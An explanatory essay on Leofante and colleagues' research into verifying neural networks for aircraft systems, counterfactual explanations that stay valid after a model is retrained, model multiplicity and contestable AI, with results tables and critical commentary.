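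They tested 20 correctly classified images, with a limit of two hours for each. At a radius of 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 robust. At 0.001, it proved 6 robust, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, it proved none robust and found 10 counterexamples, including a vehicle to which the network gave a new label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary digital image. The proofs are correct, but they cover much smaller changes to an image than a change in the weather would cause. The network also had an overall error rate of 30%, which proofs about correctly classified images cannot reduce.

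The second system predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, and rejects the landing if the probability is above 0.75. Its network had only eight inputs (the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and vehicle) and two layers of 128 ReLUs. Venus answered every query in under a second. For changes of up to 1.5 in every input, the predicted probability stayed below the threshold around all 50 safe situations and above it around 45 of the 50 that ended in a collision.

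Kouvaros and colleagues raise the possibility that the five failures are not errors. If the vehicle moves more slowly, it may miss the aircraft, and then the network should change its answer. Robustness only means that the answer stays the same, even if the safe answer has changed.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) then studied a larger Boeing network, with 75 layers and about two million parameters. The network finds 16 points on a runway in a camera image, and a separate program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The requirement was that none of the 16 points should move when the image changed.

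The team sped up Venus by starting with quick, rough estimates of the range at each ReLU. These were enough to settle many units, and Venus used its slower, more precise method only on the rest. It had three hours for each of 20 images:

- For brightness changes of up to 0.05, it proved 16 robust and found counterexamples for 4.
- For contrast changes of up to 0.05, it proved 18 robust and found counterexamples for 2.
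- For independent noise in each pixel, it proved all 20 robust at a radius of 0.00000001. At 0.001 it proved none, found 8 counterexamples and ran out of time on 12.

Only the noise tests ran out of time, probably because noise can change each of the image's 12,544 pixels separately, while a brightness change applies one number to the whole image. The counterexamples may be the more useful result. Many looked identical to the original image, and Kouvaros and colleagues took them as a warning about using the network in flight. They did not measure how much error a moved point would cause in the calculated position, so some counterexamples could be harmless.

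### Limits

Network size is the main obstacle named in both aircraft papers. Two million parameters was a record for this type of network in 2023, but large language models have billions. The 2021 team noted that a complete verifier would eventually settle the queries that had timed out. However, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, and settling those queries could take a very long time.

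In 2023 they suggested pairing verification with lighter checks while the system runs, much as Leofante had done for the humanoid robot. Others, including Feng, Singh and colleagues, have continued in that direction. Their *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a humanoid is about to fall beyond recovery. The monitor treats situations it is very uncertain about as unrecoverable.

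The gap between the verified property and real safety is harder to close with computing power. A proof about 20 images does not cover the next one, and verifying a network does not show that the aircraft it helps to fly is safe. The 2021 team wanted richer requirements and analysis of the whole system over time, but warned that this analysis makes the problem of size worse.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the pruning study, Marabou sometimes stopped at once and reported that its constraints had no solution, which would normally mean that no attack exists. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical errors and counted these cases as timeouts. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that a mistaken report of safety should fail the check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making these proofs smaller.

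## Counterfactual explanations that survive a change of model

Leofante's verification work kept the network fixed and varied its input. With Francesca Toni's group at Imperial, he studied what happens when the network changes instead. For example, a bank might refuse a mortgage and tell the applicant that a medium credit rating would have been enough. The applicant spends a year improving the rating. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on new data, then refuses the applicant again based on the new model's output.

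If the bank honoured its old advice, it would be lending to someone whom its current model rates as a bad risk. In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023) proposed giving only advice that would still work after an ordinary update. They tested several existing methods for producing counterfactuals and found serious weaknesses in all of them.

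A counterfactual is usually defined as the nearest input that gets the wanted decision, where "nearest" often means the smallest total change across all features. This definition keeps the advice easy to follow, but it is also part of the reason counterfactuals can fail when the model changes. It places them at the edge of the region the model accepts, where a slight change to the model can reverse the decision.

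A counterfactual is robust to a set of changed models if every model in the set gives it the wanted decision. Jiang and colleagues define the set as every model whose parameters θ′ᵢ each differ from the original parameters θᵢ by at most a number δ, so that |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ δ for every i. They point out that a bank knows the typical size of its own model updates and can choose δ to match.

### Checking every nearby model

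The set contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval abstraction replaces each parameter with the range from δ below its value to δ above it. A solver then finds the lowest score that any combination of values in those ranges can give the counterfactual. If that score is high enough for acceptance, the counterfactual is robust.

Suppose a toy model scores applicants on two features as x₁ + x₂ − 10 and accepts those who score 0 or above. Its three parameters are the two weights, both equal to 1, and the constant −10. An applicant at (4, 4) scores −2. Raising the first feature by 2 gives the counterfactual (6, 4), which scores exactly 0.

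If each parameter can shift by up to 0.1, then in the worst case both weights fall to 0.9 and the constant falls to −10.1. The counterfactual then scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 − 10.1 = −1.1, so it is no longer valid. The point (7.3, 4) has a worst score of 0.9 × 11.3 − 10.1 = 0.07, so it remains valid, but the applicant must raise the first feature by 3.3 instead of 2 to reach it.

The 2023 definition also requires every model in the set to refuse the original applicant, since an applicant the new model would accept needs no advice. The highest possible score for (4, 4) is 1.1 × 8 − 9.9 = −1.1, so the condition holds.

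In a neural network, a change in one layer alters what the next layer receives, so the worst combination of changes is much harder to find. The group uses the same kind of solver as the Boeing studies.

### Results on retrained models

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to produce robust advice. The first generates an ordinary counterfactual and tests whether it is robust. If the test fails, the method allows a larger distance from the original input and tries again. This method is called MCE-R when a solver finds the nearest counterfactual at each attempt. The second method, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest real record that passes the test. RNCE always finds an answer if the data contain one, and its advice is less likely to describe an unrealistic person.

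They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each, on datasets about income, reoffending, consumer credit and home-equity loans. For each method they generated counterfactuals for 20 people, repeated this five times, and checked the results on 15 retrained networks. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that remained valid, with the average distance from the original person in brackets. ST-CE is an existing method designed to give robust counterfactuals, but without a proof that they are robust.

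| Method | Income | Reoffending | Consumer credit | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 48.5% (0.009) | 25.6% (0.019) | 63.3% (0.016) | 22.0% (0.014) |
| ST-CE | 98.7% (0.046) | 99.9% (0.039) | 100% (0.041) | 100% (0.078) |
| MCE-R | 100% (0.021) | 99.8% (0.035) | 100% (0.022) | 100% (0.031) |
| RNCE | 100% (0.057) | 100% (0.039) | 100% (0.040) | 100% (0.083) |

The nearest counterfactuals often failed after retraining, including almost four in five of them on the home-equity data. MCE-R prevented nearly all of these failures, but its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far from the original input. ST-CE was almost as reliable, so MCE-R's main practical advantage over it was suggesting smaller changes. But MCE-R's suggestions were less typical of the data than those of ST-CE or RNCE, and a small change is of little use if it produces an odd combination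 of features.

The proofs don't cover all the results in the table. Jiang and colleagues chose δ by raising it until every counterfactual in a separate validation set survived retraining. The values they found were small, and matched the parameter changes they saw after updating a network with only about 2% of the new data. Some of the 15 networks had been retrained from scratch, which can change the parameters by any amount. The counterfactuals survived those changes too in the experiments, but the proofs don't guarantee that they will.

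A larger δ gives a stronger guarantee, but the counterfactuals are farther from the original inputs and take longer to compute. When the group set δ to match an update with 10% of the new data, RNCE's average distance on the home-equity data rose from 0.083 to 0.150, and the time for 20 people rose from 33 to 671 seconds, on a network with at most 40 hidden neurons. The method also needs full access to the model and its training data, so it suits the bank's own engineers better than an outside auditor.

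Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object to measuring a model's change by its parameters, because these can change a lot while its predictions barely change. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds that methods with formal guarantees work only for certain kinds of model, mainly neural networks. The objection about parameters seems right to me in principle, though how much it matters depends on how a bank updates its model.

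### Sampling instead of proving

In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Marzari, Leofante and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allowed change to the model would invalidate a counterfactual is NP-complete, like the verification problem. They showed how to turn a standard kind of logic puzzle into a network whose adjustable weights act as the puzzle's true-or-false variables.

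They conclude that practical exact algorithms are out of reach, which is too strong. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers of this type have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s and often solve problems that are hard in theory. Still, exact checking of large networks will probably remain slow.

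Their alternative, APΔS, draws models at random from the allowed range and tests the counterfactual on each. If the counterfactual were valid for less than a fraction R of all allowed models, the chance that it would be valid for all n sampled models would be below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, that bound is about 0.001. So if the counterfactual is valid for all 1,378, one can be 99.9% confident that it is valid for at least 99.5% of the allowed models. The number of samples needed does not depend on the network's size.

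In the toy example, the point (7.2, 4) has a worst-case score of −0.02, so the interval test rejects it. But if the three parameters shift independently and at random, only about six combinations in a million push the score below 0. The sampling test would almost certainly accept this point, which would save the applicant a little effort.

The method does not protect against the remaining 0.5%. This would matter little if updates were random draws from the range, but retraining pushes many parameters in whatever direction the new data favour, so a real update could be one of the failures much more often than once in 200 times.

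Marzari and colleagues compared 50 counterfactuals per method on each of four datasets also used in the 2023 paper. On the diabetes data, the average distance was 0.077 with sampling and 0.212 with the interval method, and all 50 sampling counterfactuals survived retraining. Marzari and colleagues write that the shorter distances come "without sacrificing robustness", which is true for three of the datasets. On the credit data, 94% of the sampling counterfactuals survived, against 100% for the interval method. Retraining on that data had changed a parameter by 1.28, far more than the 0.05 covered by either guarantee.

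### An independent comparison

Each of these studies chose its own model changes, which makes their scores hard to compare. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran the same tests on six robust methods and two simple ones. They trained five networks on each of four datasets. For every network they made 200 altered versions, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new random starting values, resampled training data, wrong labels, a different architecture and small parameter shifts. They generated each counterfactual once and then checked it on the altered models, none of which was used to produce it.

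The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that survived, with distances in brackets on a different scale from the earlier table. "Nearest record" picks the closest accepted person in the training data. BetaRCE, from *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), tests candidates on a sample of models that the user considers realistic, here 32 retrained ones. RobX checks how stable the current model's answer is when the input changes slightly.

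| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| Nearest record | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RobX (balanced setting) | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |

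RNCE's survival rate was at least 95% for every dataset and kind of change. Part of this comes from using real records, since the nearest record alone did nearly as well on the breast cancer data. On the other three datasets, the interval test seems to have helped, adding 12 to 17 percentage points with a modest increase in distance.

The proof explains little of this success. Kostrzewa and Zięba set δ to only 0.005, and attribute RNCE's survival under retraining to the way they retrained their models. A different retraining procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee. RobX, which has no proof of this kind, was slightly more reliable than RNCE at similar distances on three of the datasets.

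APΔS always gave the closest counterfactuals, but its reliability varied widely. On the breast cancer data, 94% survived small parameter shifts but only 11% survived retraining from new random starting values. Small shifts were the mildest change in the study, altering 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for resampled training data.

Kostrzewa and Zięba also tried giving APΔS a much larger range, based on the differences between independently trained networks. Some parameters differed by 0.6 to nearly 1, and in a small trial the method then found no counterfactual. This strongly supports Hamman and colleagues' objection, because the method could not cover the larger parameter changes even though separately trained networks usually make the same predictions.

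The comparison leaves out MCE-R, the interval method with the shortest distances, and covers only numerical data and yes-or-no decisions. It also does not account for features that people cannot change, such as age. Still, it gives a bank that retrains its model from scratch good reason to choose RNCE, BetaRCE or RobX over APΔS.

### Typical cases and missing data

Leofante has also tried to make these methods easier to use and compare. The group's RobustX software library, released in 2025, collects methods for robust counterfactuals. His book with Matthew Wicker, from the same year, introduces the wider problem of making explanations robust.

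LAPACE, a method accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), does not use parameter ranges. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) train a second model to learn a few typical cases for each decision. LAPACE then draws a path from the applicant to each typical accepted case. The applicant can stop soon after the path enters the accepted region, or go further for more safety. In the paper's tests, the cases at the ends of the paths stayed valid on all 20 retrained classifiers.

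LAPACE needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider could use it, but it doesn't guarantee that its explanations will survive a change of model. It gives every applicant the same end points, so its guarantee that two similar applicants receive the same ones is less impressive than it sounds. These end points describe typical successful borrowers, which may not be what someone who narrowly missed a loan wants to know.

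In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) asked whether robust methods also help when part of the input is missing. In their example, a power plant's humidity sensor fails, and an operator wants to know what to change to raise the plant's output. Software can fill in a likely humidity, but a change recommended from that estimate may not work at the actual humidity.

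They tested ten methods, mostly from RobustX, on four datasets. With one value missing, the recommended change worked on the true input in a median of 85.6% of cases for robust methods and 71.3% for the others. With three missing, the figures fell to 70.3% and 58.9%. Methods designed to withstand model changes therefore also handle missing values better, though they were not designed to, but not well enough to rely on when several values are missing.

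### When equally accurate models disagree

A bank may also have several models to choose from at once that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases, a situation called model multiplicity. The group's survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), treats robustness to model multiplicity as a separate category, alongside robustness to model changes, to small differences in the input and to people following the advice imperfectly.

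Suppose three models refuse an applicant and two accept. A majority vote gives a refusal, but a counterfactual from one of the three may not work on the other models. The applicant could follow the advice and still be refused again.

*Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (2023) deals with this through computational argumentation. The conference version was a runner-up for best paper at the 2024 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The method treats every model and every counterfactual as an argument. Two models attack each other if they reach opposite decisions on the applicant. A model and its own counterfactual support each other, while a model and another model's counterfactual conflict if the counterfactual would not work on that model. The bank can also state preferences, such as a preference for simpler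 models, which determine the direction of some attacks.

The method then looks for a group of models and counterfactuals that don't conflict with each other and can defend against attacks from outside the group. The applicant receives the decision made by the models in this group and counterfactuals that work on all of them. The advice may still fail on the models left out, so the benefit depends on the bank continuing to use the chosen group.

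Argumentation researchers also have several rules for deciding which arguments to accept, and different rules can select different sets. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) extends the method from one rule to four and adds tests of how well it scales. A bank would still need a reason for choosing one rule over another, since the choice could affect who gets a loan.

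In a paper on representation consistency at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), Leofante, Jiang, Toni and others worked on a related problem, which is that a language model can give different answers when asked the same question several times. The usual remedy is to take the most common answer. Their method also compares the model's internal activity across the responses that reached each answer, and gives less weight to an answer if that activity varied a lot. They reported modest gains in accuracy on reasoning problems. Consistency is only a clue that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake in the same way every time.

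### Contesting a decision

Even a perfectly robust counterfactual shows people how to satisfy the model, and the model may be wrong. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues make this criticism in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), adding that a counterfactual doesn't allow follow-up questions or explain the reasoning behind the decision. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but the paper argues that most AI systems have no way to support this.

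In their example, a lending model rejects applicants who have taken career breaks. The advice from a counterfactual would be to have no breaks, which is useless to an applicant. If the applicant can see the rule, they can object that the break was parental leave, and the lender can add an exception.

Leofante and colleagues derive four requirements from cases like this. The system must explain its decisions, the person must be able to give grounds for an objection, the two must be able to exchange information, and the system must be able to correct itself when an objection succeeds. They argue that computational argumentation, which already works with reasons for and against a claim, is "ideally suited" to meeting these requirements.

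The four requirements are convincing, but the word "needs" in the title is harder to defend. A clear explanation, an appeal form and a human reviewer with the power to change the decision could meet all four without formal argumentation. The example also uses a model made of readable rules, where adding an exception is easy. With a neural network, someone would first have to extract arguments that faithfully reflect how it reaches decisions, then change the network without causing new mistakes, a difficulty Leofante also met in his work on repair. Argumentation could organise the dispute, but someone would still have to check whether the applicant's evidence is true.
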